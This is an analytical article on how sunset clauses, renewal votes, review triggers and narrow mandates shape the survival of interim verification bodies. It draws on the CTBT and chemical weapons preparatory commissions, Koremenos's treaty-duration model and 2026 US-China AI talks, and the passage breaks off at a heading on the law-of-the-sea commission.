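# Sunset clauses, review triggers and mandate limits for interim verification bodies

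## Interim verification bodies and how they go wrong

An interim verification body prepares or carries out checks on compliance with an international agreement until a permanent arrangement takes over. Governments have used such bodies mainly in arms control, and some writers now propose one for artificial intelligence (AI), where no permanent arrangement exists yet. Founders have tried to keep these bodies temporary by writing expiry dates, renewal votes, compulsory reviews and narrow lists of tasks into their rules, with mixed results.

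### Checks before a treaty takes effect

Verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether parties to an agreement are complying. It usually runs in stages, starting with states declaring what they possess or are doing. Instruments or visiting inspectors then check those declarations and look for anything undeclared. Analysts compare the results, and governments decide whether a mismatch is a clerical error, a disagreement over wording or a breach. States care most about verification when cheating is easy to hide and hurts the honest party. A government that scraps a weapon while its rival secretly keeps one ends up worse off than if neither had signed, so it may prefer not to sign without a way to check.

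Verification systems take years to build, and treaties take effect slowly. After diplomats sign a treaty, each state must normally ratify it, which means giving formal consent, often through a vote in parliament. The treaty usually enters into force, or becomes legally binding, once a set number or list of states has ratified it. Until then, the permanent organisation it describes does not legally exist, so it cannot hire engineers or lease a building. If nobody else built the verification system in the meantime, no one could detect violations when the treaty took effect. Parliaments with doubts may also be more willing to ratify if they can see the checks already working.

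For this reason, signatories often set up a preparatory commission, an interim body that prepares the treaty's organisation before the treaty takes effect. The best-known one serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions. According to the CTBTO's own account, *The Preparatory Commission*, the signatories founded it by a resolution in New York on 19 November 1996, and its staff opened their offices in Vienna in March 1997. Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member. Members take decisions in a plenary, and working groups on administration and on verification draft proposals for it.

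A technical secretariat is the standing staff of such a body, who install the instruments, analyse the data and keep the accounts. The one in Vienna is called the Provisional Technical Secretariat because the permanent organisation does not exist yet. Its work follows from the commission's mandate, the written statement of what the commission may and must do. The mandate covers promoting ratification, preparing the first conference of the treaty's parties, and having a worldwide verification system ready on the day the treaty takes effect. That system comprises 321 monitoring stations, 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive particles and gases, a data centre that already operates provisionally, and the ability to carry out on-site inspections. About 80% of the budget goes to verification.

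The test-ban treaty will take effect 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when they negotiated it. Thirty years after the negotiations, some of them still have not ratified it. Any one of the 44 can delay the treaty for all the others by not ratifying, so neither the commission nor most of its members can determine how long the interim period lasts.

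### Limbo, mandate creep and early closure

An interim body is in limbo when it outlives its planned period because the permanent arrangement never arrives. Its members have to keep funding it, as the signatories of the test-ban treaty fund the Vienna commission every year. The body also has only part of its intended powers. The commission's stations already collect data, but on-site inspection becomes available only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, members can study a suspicious signal but cannot use the treaty to send inspectors to its source.

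A more speculative worry is that signatories receive the benefits of monitoring whether or not the remaining states ratify, which may weaken the pressure on everyone to bring the treaty into force. This effect is hard to measure, and it is probably small compared with the security reasons that keep a state from ratifying. Among commissions stuck in interim status, one that runs a working network for decades is in a much better position than one that only maintains an empty office, even if neither has reached the end its founders planned.

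Mandate creep happens when staff, or a few influential members, expand a body's work beyond what its founders authorised without the members knowingly approving the change. It tends to begin with spare capacity. A body has sensors, data and skilled people, its main task is waiting on events elsewhere, and somebody asks for help with a neighbouring problem, often for good reason. The Vienna commission, for instance, has agreements to send data from its stations in near-real time to national tsunami warning centres, which can then issue faster alerts. This work is unrelated to nuclear tests, but the commission made the agreements openly with its own member states, so they are better described as an enlarged mandate than as creep.

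The distinction matters because verification depends on access. A state lets foreign instruments onto its territory for a stated purpose. If it later finds that the data are being used for another, it has reason to restrict access, and its neighbours have reason to hesitate before granting any. This concern would be especially acute for inspections of AI data centres, since equipment that can confirm what a computer is doing might also reveal commercial or military secrets.

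The opposite mistake to limbo is closing a body while it is still needed. This can happen when an expiry date passes, a vote to extend fails, or members stop paying. The Vienna commission has a safeguard against non-payment, under which a state that has not paid its dues 365 days after the request can lose its vote until it pays. Reopening a body later cannot fully repair the damage, because staff find other work, instruments fall out of calibration, and the gap in the measurements is permanent. Reopening also requires agreement among the governments that let the body close. If the closing date is public, a state with something to hide may only have to wait until then.

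Preventing one of these failures can cause another. Suppose the founders of a commission expect ratification within four years and, to be safe, set the commission to expire after six. If ratification takes ten years, checks and preparations stop for the last four. A fifteen-year term would have covered the delay, but if the treaty never took effect, the members would have paid for nine extra years of unused preparation. A fixed expiry date prevents limbo but makes early closure more likely, and moving the date reduces one risk only by increasing the other. The founders have to choose the date before they know how long ratification will take or whether it will happen at all.

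Removing the end date protects a body from early closure but brings back limbo and the idle capacity from which creep begins. A narrow mandate limits creep but can make a body obsolete. If an AI verification body had authority over only one kind of chip and developers moved to another, it could not act until its members amended the text, and members who saw it idle might well decide to close it. Side work can help protect a body from closure, which is one reason staff and members do not always resist growth in its tasks. For example, a government with little interest in nuclear testing may still keep paying for monitoring stations because it values their tsunami warnings.

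### The devices, and what exactly they end

A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a fixed date unless someone acts to extend it. Drafters can also tie the ending to an event, such as the first meeting of a treaty's parties.

A renewal vote is a decision to extend a body's mandate, which otherwise lapses. In practice it resembles a short, recurring sunset clause, so members expect to vote and can rewrite the mandate each time.

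A review clause requires members to examine a body's work, but does not end the body if they fail to agree. The review trigger is the date, request or event that obliges them to hold the review.

A narrow mandate limits what a body may do, but not how long it exists. It works only if someone with the authority to object checks the body's activities against its mandate from time to time.

How these devices work depends heavily on the default rule, which determines what happens to a body if its members decide nothing. A body with a sunset clause closes unless its members renew it, while a body with only a review clause continues unless they decide to close it. Voting rules determine who can block that decision. A veto holder is a state that can block a decision by itself. It can close a body that needs renewal by refusing to renew it, and it can keep an open-ended body alive by refusing to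 close it, a power known as a reverse veto.

Drafters also have to decide whether the device applies to the body, one of its powers or the underlying agreement, a distinction that discussions of sunset clauses often blur. If the body ends, the obligations it was checking may continue. Ending one of its powers, such as the right to make visits at short notice, leaves the rest of its work in place. Ending the agreement removes the obligations themselves. In Vienna, closing the commission would leave the treaty and its signatures intact but no organisation to run the stations. Withdrawing the commission's authority to make tsunami agreements would hardly affect the monitoring of nuclear tests. If the signatories abandoned the treaty, the stations could in principle go on recording, but the commission would no longer have a treaty to prepare for.

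A time limit on a particular power may be enough for a state that fears intrusion, and the other parties give up far less than they would with a time limit on the whole body. If a state doubts the agreement itself, it will want a way out of the obligations, and an expiry date for the inspectors will not satisfy it.

### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no AI treaty has a verification body, and governments have not agreed on an international inspectorate for AI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have a dialogue and a plan for a warning channel.

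The talks grew out of the leaders' meetings and the trade negotiations of 2026. During the Beijing summit in May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue within the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

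President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. The two wordings, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise nearly match. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November ("by November" in the American version), and set up a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the working-level contacts important.

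*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the opening of the UN General Assembly. It is a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict controls on AI. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A declaration of principle does not provide inspectors, and a verification scheme without the United States would leave out several of the companies that build the most advanced models.

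By November the US-China incident channel was still a plan. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. A week later the exchange had not yet taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have since published a result from the exchange or confirmed that it took place.

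Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

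Bessent gave the most specific account, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is therefore safest to treat the understanding as a political statement that one side has described in detail, with no known text and no means of checking it.

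The incident channel is the closest thing to an institution here, but it falls short of verification. As Bessent describes it, each side would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a channel can prevent a misunderstanding when both governments want to prevent it, but it gives neither a way to discover an incident that the other has decided to conceal. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) lists exchanging methods for testing models among the two governments' plans. That exchange could be more useful to a future inspectorate, because inspectors would need test procedures that both sides accept.

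An AI verification body founded now would start from a weaker position than the Vienna commission did in 1996. The commission had a signed treaty, a list of states whose ratification would bring the treaty into force, and a description of the organisation that would replace it. An AI body would have no treaty whose entry into force could end the interim period, and no agreed obligation on which to base its mandate. Its founders could pick an end date, but they would have little basis for choosing one. The alternative is to begin with technical preparation, which means researching, testing and building verification tools before an agreement exists. Laboratories and national institutes can do much of that work without an international body.

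Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as topics for that meeting.

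## How the default rule and the voting rule decide whether a body survives

When decisions require unanimity, an open-ended body continues as long as one member wants to keep it, but a body that needs renewal closes if one member objects. The same members with the same opinions can therefore keep a body under one default and close it under the other.

The default matters less as the required majority falls. Suppose a body has n members, all of them vote, and any decision takes k votes. An open-ended body continues if at least n − k + 1 members support it, because the rest are too few to close it, while a body that needs renewal continues only if at least k members support it. With five members and a unanimity rule, the open-ended body needs one supporter and the other needs five. If four votes are enough, they need two and four. Under a simple majority, both need three, and the default matters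 only when members fail to vote.

### The reverse veto

The international law scholar David Caron described the reverse veto in a 1993 study of the legitimacy of the United Nations Security Council. The Council needs nine of its fifteen votes for a substantive decision, and any of its five permanent members can block one. The reverse veto arises when the Council has adopted a measure with no end date, such as the sanctions in force against Iraq when Caron wrote. Lifting the measure takes a new decision, which any permanent member can block. One state can therefore prolong a measure long after most of the governments that voted for it have changed their minds.

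Caron proposed specifying in the original resolution how the measure would end. The Council could set an expiry date or include a modified voting clause, under which an agreed majority could end the measure and no single permanent member could block that decision. The timing matters because a hesitant state has the most leverage before the measure is adopted, when its vote is still needed. Afterwards, a state that benefits from the reverse veto has little reason to give it up.

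An expiry date removes the reverse veto but lets any permanent member end the measure by blocking its renewal. The modified voting clause avoids this but raises a legal difficulty, because the UN Charter fixes how the Council votes and a resolution cannot amend the Charter. The resolution might get around this by stating that the measure lapses once, say, ten members have asked for its end. The permanent members would already have approved that condition, so the Council would need no further decision.

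They would still have to approve it first. Chesterman (2025), reviewing a book on Council reform, describes how even modest procedural changes run up against the permanent members' entrenched position. Founders of a new verification body would have more freedom, because no charter would dictate their voting rule. But they would face the same politics if the states whose facilities most need inspecting insisted on a veto as a condition of joining.

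### A worked example

Suppose that five veto holders vote each year on whether to renew a body, and that each refuses with probability 0.03, independently of the others and of earlier votes. The chance that all five agree in a given year is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86. The chance that the body survives five renewals is below one half. Ten renewals require fifty agreements, so the chance that it survives the decade is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 0.22.

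Founders can improve these odds by holding fewer votes or by lowering the required majority. Two five-yearly renewals need only ten acts of consent, so the body survives with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. If the votes stay yearly but only four of the five must consent, each renewal succeeds with probability 0.99, and all ten succeed with probability of about 0.92. In this example, removing the individual veto raises the chance of survival more than cutting the number of votes by four fifths.

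The gain from longer terms also depends on the assumption, which may well be wrong, that a state has the same 3% chance of refusing a five-year term as a one-year term. A government may be more reluctant to approve five years of inspections, and it has had five years to collect grievances. If each state's chance of refusal at each five-yearly vote were about 14%, ten-year survival would be back at 0.22. Longer terms help most against short-lived quarrels, because a dispute that starts and ends in the third year of a term is over before the next vote.

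Suppose members are much less friendly, and each favours closure with probability 0.3 in any given year. If an open-ended body closes only when all five agree, its chance of closing in a given year is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and its chance of surviving ten years is about 0.98. If the same members had to renew it unanimously each year, its chance of surviving the decade would be roughly one in 55 million. In the table, members' attitudes stay fixed and only the two rules vary.

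| Votes needed for a decision | Ten-year survival, open-ended body | Ten-year survival, yearly renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.98 | 0.00000002 |
| Four of five | 0.73 | 0.002 |
| Three of five | 0.17 | 0.17 |

High survival under the unanimity rule, such as the 0.98 here, is weak evidence that members find a body useful, so it should not reassure anyone who worries about limbo. If each member favoured closure with probability 0.6 in any year, most years would have a majority for closing, but the body would still have about a 45% chance of surviving ten years.

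### Why real refusals do not behave like this

Treating refusals as independent exaggerates the danger of frequent votes, for two reasons. First, governments' refusals are linked, because allies tend to vote together and a crisis can turn several states against a body at once. If all five holders in the example always refused in the same years, at the same 3% rate, ten yearly renewals would succeed with probability 0.74 instead of 0.22. Second, attitudes persist. A government that has renewed a body four times will probably do so a fifth time, and a government that has turned hostile will not soften just because a year has passed.

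Bargaining makes the probabilities even harder to interpret. At a renewal deadline, each veto holder can demand something in return for its consent. A state that would lose little from the body's closure, when the others would lose a great deal, can threaten to refuse unless it gets a narrower mandate, a smaller budget or a concession in an unrelated dispute. The others will often agree, so the threat may recur at every renewal without the body ever closing. Counting failed renewals would then miss most of the veto's effects. Some bodies will still lapse by accident, because no government knows exactly how much the others would give up to avoid closure, and one may demand too much.

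Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, mentions this kind of leverage in short-term American food-aid agreements. The United States could promise to continue the relationship, or threaten to end it, to pursue other foreign policy aims in the recipient country. It had this leverage because the recipient needed the next agreement more. Members of a verification body that value its inspections more than a veto holder does would be in a similar position to the recipient.

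*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, an article in the Harvard International Law Journal, argues that a state expecting to grow more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make an agreement hard to leave. Rising states therefore have a reason to prefer short terms, since they can expect a better bargain next time. By the same reasoning, a state in relative decline should want to fix today's terms for as long as it can. Two governments may therefore disagree about a sunset clause even when they agree on everything the body should do.

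The renewal deadline may affect the work of inspectors in particular. A secretariat that needs a state's consent to renew its mandate has a motive to delay an unwelcome finding about that state just before the decision. An open-ended mandate with a reverse veto gives staff more protection, although members can still apply pressure through the budget.

### Koremenos's model of treaty duration

Barbara Koremenos's 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* offers an explanation for why states use fixed terms even though renewal is risky. A shortened version appears in *International Law and International Relations*, edited by Simmons and Steinberg (2007). In her model, a fixed term lets states try an agreement before they commit to it permanently. They know roughly how large its total benefits will be, but they learn how those benefits are divided only by living under it.

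Her example is a $25 billion joint research venture from which two countries each expect to gain half. A year later, the first country's national income is $50 billion higher than expected. The venture may have caused the increase, or good weather may have produced a large harvest. One year of figures is not enough to identify the cause, but several years can narrow it down.

The formal version has two parties. After setting each country's normal outcome to zero, Koremenos writes their results in period t as:

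Y₁,ₜ = m + e + u₁,ₜ

Y₂,ₜ = g − (m + e) + u₂,ₜ

Here g is the total gain and m is the share that the first party expects. The term e is the difference between the expected and the actual division, so whatever one party gains from it, the other loses. It is fixed when the agreement begins. The u terms are noise, which is unrelated to the agreement and takes new values each period. The parties see only their total results and have to infer e from them.

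States in the model can make no agreement, sign one agreement for two periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. Renegotiating uses up some of their gains, but it lets them adjust the terms so that each party again expects its original share. The states are risk averse, meaning they would accept a smaller average gain to avoid a bad result. If they were not, they would always sign for an indefinite period and avoid the loss from renegotiating. They would renegotiate every time they learned something if doing so used up none of their gains.

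The article has no formula that yields the best number of years. It derives the direction in which the choice moves:

- Greater uncertainty about the division of gains (a higher variance of e) favours a limited term, because there is more to correct.
- More noise (a higher variance of u) favours a single long agreement, because the parties learn less before they renegotiate. If they do choose a limited first term, more noise makes the best term longer.
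- Higher renegotiation costs favour fewer renegotiations. These costs rise with the number of parties.

A standard result from statistics, not taken from the article, shows why noise lengthens the first term. Suppose both kinds of shock follow a normal distribution, the variance of the noise is r times the variance of e, and the parties get one observation a year. After T years they have removed a share T/(T + r) of their initial uncertainty. If r is 4, they remove 20% of it after one year, 50% after four and 75% after twelve. A review after one year would mostly reflect luck, but after the fourth year the parties learn only half as much in the next eight years as they did in the first four.

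Koremenos also simulated the choice. She set the total gain at 8, split evenly in expectation, and the cost of renegotiation at 0.5, and let each shock take the value −2, 0 or 2. When she raised the probability of each nonzero value of e from 0.3 to 0.5, the better option changed from the single long agreement to the renegotiated one. Raising the noise had the opposite effect. Both options gave an expected utility of around 5.4, differing by only a few hundredths, while having no agreement gave between 5.1 and 5.2. For these parameter values, at least, choosing the worse option lowers expected utility much less than failing to agree.

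Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Germany, Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to bind themselves permanently because they did not know how the treaty would affect their security or nuclear industries. Some of this uncertainty concerned the inspectors. Japan's nuclear industry worried about the cost of inspections, and many governments feared that the inspectorate would demand more and more access without making inspections more reliable.

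Koremenos argues that states disagreed over how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should last because some had more to lose than others. The nuclear powers had little to lose from the treaty, while a country that had given up the bomb could lose badly if its neighbours had not. Supporters of unlimited duration answered that an end date would push states to acquire weapons before it arrived. The negotiators settled on a first term of 25 years, after which a conference would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could make that choice, so no single state could veto the extension. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

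### What her treaty sample shows

More than half of the agreements in Koremenos's data set have a fixed duration. According to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the share is just over half for environmental agreements and above 80% for economic ones. The data set contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty register and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged the problem behind each agreement and a separate group recorded its provisions, which reduces the risk that coders would find the pattern they expected.

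The sample also supports the model's main prediction. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about how cooperation would turn out, and Koremenos reports strong statistical evidence that such agreements are more likely to have an end date. An earlier test, Koremenos (2005), *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that fixed terms become more common as uncertainty and risk aversion rise, and less common as renegotiation becomes more burdensome. These correlations between the problems states faced and the terms they wrote show that negotiators behave roughly as the model predicts, but not whether agreements with the predicted term work better.

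Cooperation can outlast an agreement's end date. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota and ran for a limited term. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand, so they probably could not have agreed on a permanent division. Successor agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first and last of these agreements. The cooperation lasted about 25 years, but a study that measured the lifespan of each agreement separately would have recorded it as ending several times in that period.

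Fixed terms may also help states reach agreement sooner. The research note *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long for agreements without an end date. Governments have less reason to bargain hard over terms they can renegotiate in a few years. But states might also choose unlimited terms for subjects that are harder to negotiate, which may explain part of the difference.

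But short agreements can also discourage investment, a problem that the climate literature has worked out most clearly. A country that develops clean technology under a short agreement may find that its partners demand deeper emissions cuts from it in the next round because it can now make them cheaply. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a country that foresees it will invest less. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, finds that short-term contracts can leave everyone worse off than no cooperation at all. A state deciding whether to build an expensive laboratory for an interim verification body could face the same problem if the others were free to renegotiate its contribution soon after it had spent the money.

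### From treaties to bodies

Part of Koremenos's reasoning applies readily to verification bodies. States founding one do not know whose facilities inspectors will disrupt most, whose secrets will be most exposed, or who will benefit most from the findings. They can learn much of this by watching the body work. If these burdens and benefits are very uncertain at the start, founders have a reason to reopen the terms after a few years, though they should wait longer if inspection results are noisy.

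The sample is less useful here because it is a sample of agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, notes that the average agreement does not create an intergovernmental body. The high share of fixed terms among economic treaties is therefore weak evidence of how often founders put an end date on an institution, or of how those institutions fared.

The model also leaves out the risk covered by the survival calculation, that renegotiation will fail and the body will close. This can happen when there are several veto holders. The model has only two parties, who always stand to gain from cooperation and whose relative bargaining power stays constant, so renegotiation restores the original bargain with a known loss. Koremenos acknowledges that shifting bargaining power would make renegotiation less attractive to risk-averse states. A real chance of closure would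 also make it less attractive to them.

Her central uncertainty is also one that experience resolves once and for all, so a trial period followed by a permanent treaty makes sense. An interim body's founders are often more uncertain about whether the permanent arrangement will ever arrive, and running the body for another five years may teach them nothing about that. If the technology under inspection keeps changing, the burdens will keep shifting too. For such repeated shocks, Koremenos suggests a series of fixed-term agreements or, where the number of parties makes renegotiation too difficult, an institution that can adjust the terms itself, with the International Monetary Fund as her example. Making such an institution's existence depend on a unanimous vote every few years would bring back the difficulty of repeated renegotiation that it was meant to avoid.

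*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that any party can leave at any time, and whose parties learn whom the agreement favours only as disputes arise. A state that is free to leave does not need an end date to escape a bad bargain. This weakens the case for a sunset clause in a body whose members can withdraw individually, provided the body can still function without the state that leaves. An inspectorate for two rival powers could not function if either one withdrew.

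Evidence on how long bodies last suggests that their survival depends on more than legal rules. A working paper by Koremenos (2009), also titled *The Continent of International Law*, cites a count by Shanks and colleagues, which found that only two thirds of the intergovernmental organisations existing in 1981 were still active in 1992. That is a loss of about 3.6% a year, far higher than the rate for the open-ended body in the worked example. The count does not separate organisations by their default rule, and those years included the collapse of the Soviet bloc, so it cannot test the calculation directly. But a reverse veto can only prevent a formal decision to close, and can't make governments pay their dues, send delegates or admit inspectors.

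In Koremenos's model, an agreement's term ends at the same moment the parties can renegotiate it, so they have no agreement if the talks fail. Founders can separate the two events with a review clause, which keeps the old terms in force until members agree on changes. This protects inspections from a failed vote, but it also weakens the position of any state that the old terms treat badly, because the states that benefit from those terms can delay changing them.

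## Bodies that last until a treaty takes effect

When a body's mandate ends with an event, its founders do not have to guess an expiry date or vote on renewals. The body lasts until its successor is ready to take over, which in arms control usually means the first meeting of the treaty's parties. But the event may never happen, and the founders of the four commissions compared here set no fallback date in case it doesn't.

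### How the test-ban commission is supposed to end

CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) keeps the Vienna commission in existence until the conference of the treaty's parties finishes its first session (paragraph 21). The commission's assets, obligations and functions pass to the permanent organisation at that session, and the commission is to recommend how to make the transition smooth (paragraph 20). It must also give the session a final report on everything within its mandate (paragraph 19).

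Under these provisions, the treaty would take effect 180 days after the last of the 44 named states ratified it. The UN Secretary-General would then have 30 days to convene the parties, who would receive the final report and take over the stations, contracts and debts. The commission would close when the parties adjourned. It would have at least six months' notice of its closure and would continue into the treaty's first weeks in force, so the monitoring network would always have a legal operator.

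The resolution sets no expiry date and doesn't require members to vote on renewal or review whether the commission should continue. Members try for consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance, so no single state can block the commission's ordinary decisions. It is less clear whether a two-thirds vote could also close the commission, because the signatories adopted paragraph 21 themselves and did not expressly allow the commission to change it. To close the commission, the signatories would probably have to meet again and pass a new resolution.

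In practice, members have more influence over the commission's survival through its budget. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million in dues going back to 2002, and it lost its vote, as The Washington Times (2007) reported. It was responsible for nearly a quarter of an annual budget of about $100 million, and officials in Vienna feared that other countries would stop paying too. The commission survived, but if it had needed unanimous renewal each year, the United States could have closed it with one refusal.

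The founders had reason to doubt that the treaty would take effect soon. Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, reported that delegates suspended the opening session on 22 November 1996 without agreeing on a budget, structure or senior staff. India had declared that it would not sign, so many delegates expected no early entry into force. Several asked what the hurry was, and some saw the delay as a chance to save money. These governments had approved paragraph 21 only three days earlier, so optimism alone does not explain why it lacks an end date. More likely, they avoided setting one because it would have required them to plan for the treaty's failure while they were still trying to persuade other states to join.

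### Forty-four named states

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the CTBT on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect have done so. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

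The ratification dates in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that progress stalled. Of the 35 listed states that have ratified, 26 had done so by the end of 1999. Only five have ratified since the end of 2001, most recently Indonesia in February 2012. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty is now further from taking effect than it was a decade ago.

Negotiators chose the list because they wanted every state with nuclear reactors to join the treaty before it bound anyone. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want a ban that left India free to test. But such a rule is hard to satisfy even without determined opponents. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of eventually ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 0.10. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the chance would be about 0.93.

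The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, required ratification by any 65 states. Under that rule, the test-ban treaty would have come into force in the spring of 2001, since 65 states had ratified it by the autumn of 2000, and the commission would have lasted less than five years. The treaty would not have bound the United States, China or India, and some governments might have ratified more slowly if they had expected to be bound before their rivals. But its members could have inspected one another for the past 25 years.

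States cannot easily change the 44-state requirement now, because they can amend the treaty only after it enters into force, and it cannot enter into force until the requirement is met. States that have ratified could agree separately to apply the treaty among themselves, but they would have to persuade each other that this was better than waiting. Their regular conferences on speeding up ratification have not produced such an agreement.

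### The commission at thirty

The commission turned 30 on 19 November 2026. At the end of 2025, it had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations, or 91%, as meeting its technical specifications. Another eight were installed and awaiting certification, bringing the share built to 94%. Two were under construction, five were in contract negotiations, and work on 13 had not begun. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were certified to analyse radioactive particles.

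Work to complete the network has slowed. The commission certified one station in 2025, in China, and at that rate the remaining 28 would take until the 2050s. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the secretariat expects to go faster because political agreements have made progress possible in several countries where there had been little or none. This suggests that much of the remaining delay comes from waiting for host governments' consent.

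The existing stations produce data most of the time. In 2024, average data availability was about 98% for the infrasound stations, which detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 96% for the stations that collect radioactive particles. It was about 88% for the main seismic stations and 85% for the underwater stations.

The secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term appointments at the end of 2025. Its 2026 budget is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025. From 1997 to 2025, members budgeted about $3.15 billion in total, at the July 2025 exchange rate. The secretariat's finances are like those of a permanent organisation. It has kept its ageing major equipment in use longer to delay replacing it, but no longer considers this viable.

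Members have also become slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. But members let the commission keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, mostly to maintain the stations. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the frozen budget and urged states in arrears to pay (*EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

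### The chemical weapons commission, 1993 to 1997

This kind of time limit worked roughly as intended for the preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Signatories founded the commission in Paris on 13 January 1993, to last until the end of the first conference of the convention's parties. The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than January 1995. The planners therefore had to prepare for the commission to last about two years, but it lasted four years and four months.

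The Preparatory Commission used the same trigger to manage its growth. According to OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), members divided the work into two phases. In the first, the secretariat had 123 authorised posts. The second would begin with the 65th ratification, or on 16 July 1994 if that came later, and would add 106 posts during the last 180 days before the treaty took effect. This spared members from paying for a full staff while they waited. The 65th state ratified at the end of October 1996, and 148 trainee inspectors started their courses in January 1997.

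The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, and the first conference of its parties opened a week later. On 14 May the parties adopted a decision on the transfer of the Preparatory Commission's property and functions, and the conference ended ten days later. The handover also changed who made the decisions. The commission had 162 member states and had taken every decision by consensus, so any member could block a proposal. According to Kelle's *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 117 signatories came to the conference, but only the 80 that had ratified before the convention took effect could take part in its decisions.

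The preparatory commission for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ended with much of its work unfinished. Its founders had told it to draft 23 agreements and guidelines, but the OPCW's first conference could adopt only ten of them, according to *The CWC Paris Resolution* (Feakes and Kenyon, 2000). The commission had also identified another 46 issues, of which the conference settled two. The OPCW therefore inherited nearly 60 open questions.

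The OPCW was able to work despite the issues the preparatory commission had left unresolved. States began submitting declarations of their chemical weapons and industry in May, and the first inspections started in June. Feakes and Kenyon found that once inspectors and governments had practical experience, the OPCW quite easily resolved a number of issues that had occupied the commission for years, while others turned out not to need an answer. Kenyon had been the commission's executive secretary and Feakes had worked for the OPCW, so they had some reason to judge both bodies favourably, but the dates of the first inspections support their account. Experience also led to new disputes, chiefly over how to select industrial sites for inspection after the United States failed to submit its industry declaration for three years.

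If the founders had required the commission to finish its list before it closed, any member could have prolonged the commission by blocking a single guideline. They instead tied its closure to an outside event, which forced a handover that members might have put off.

### The law-of-the-sea commission, 1983 to 1994

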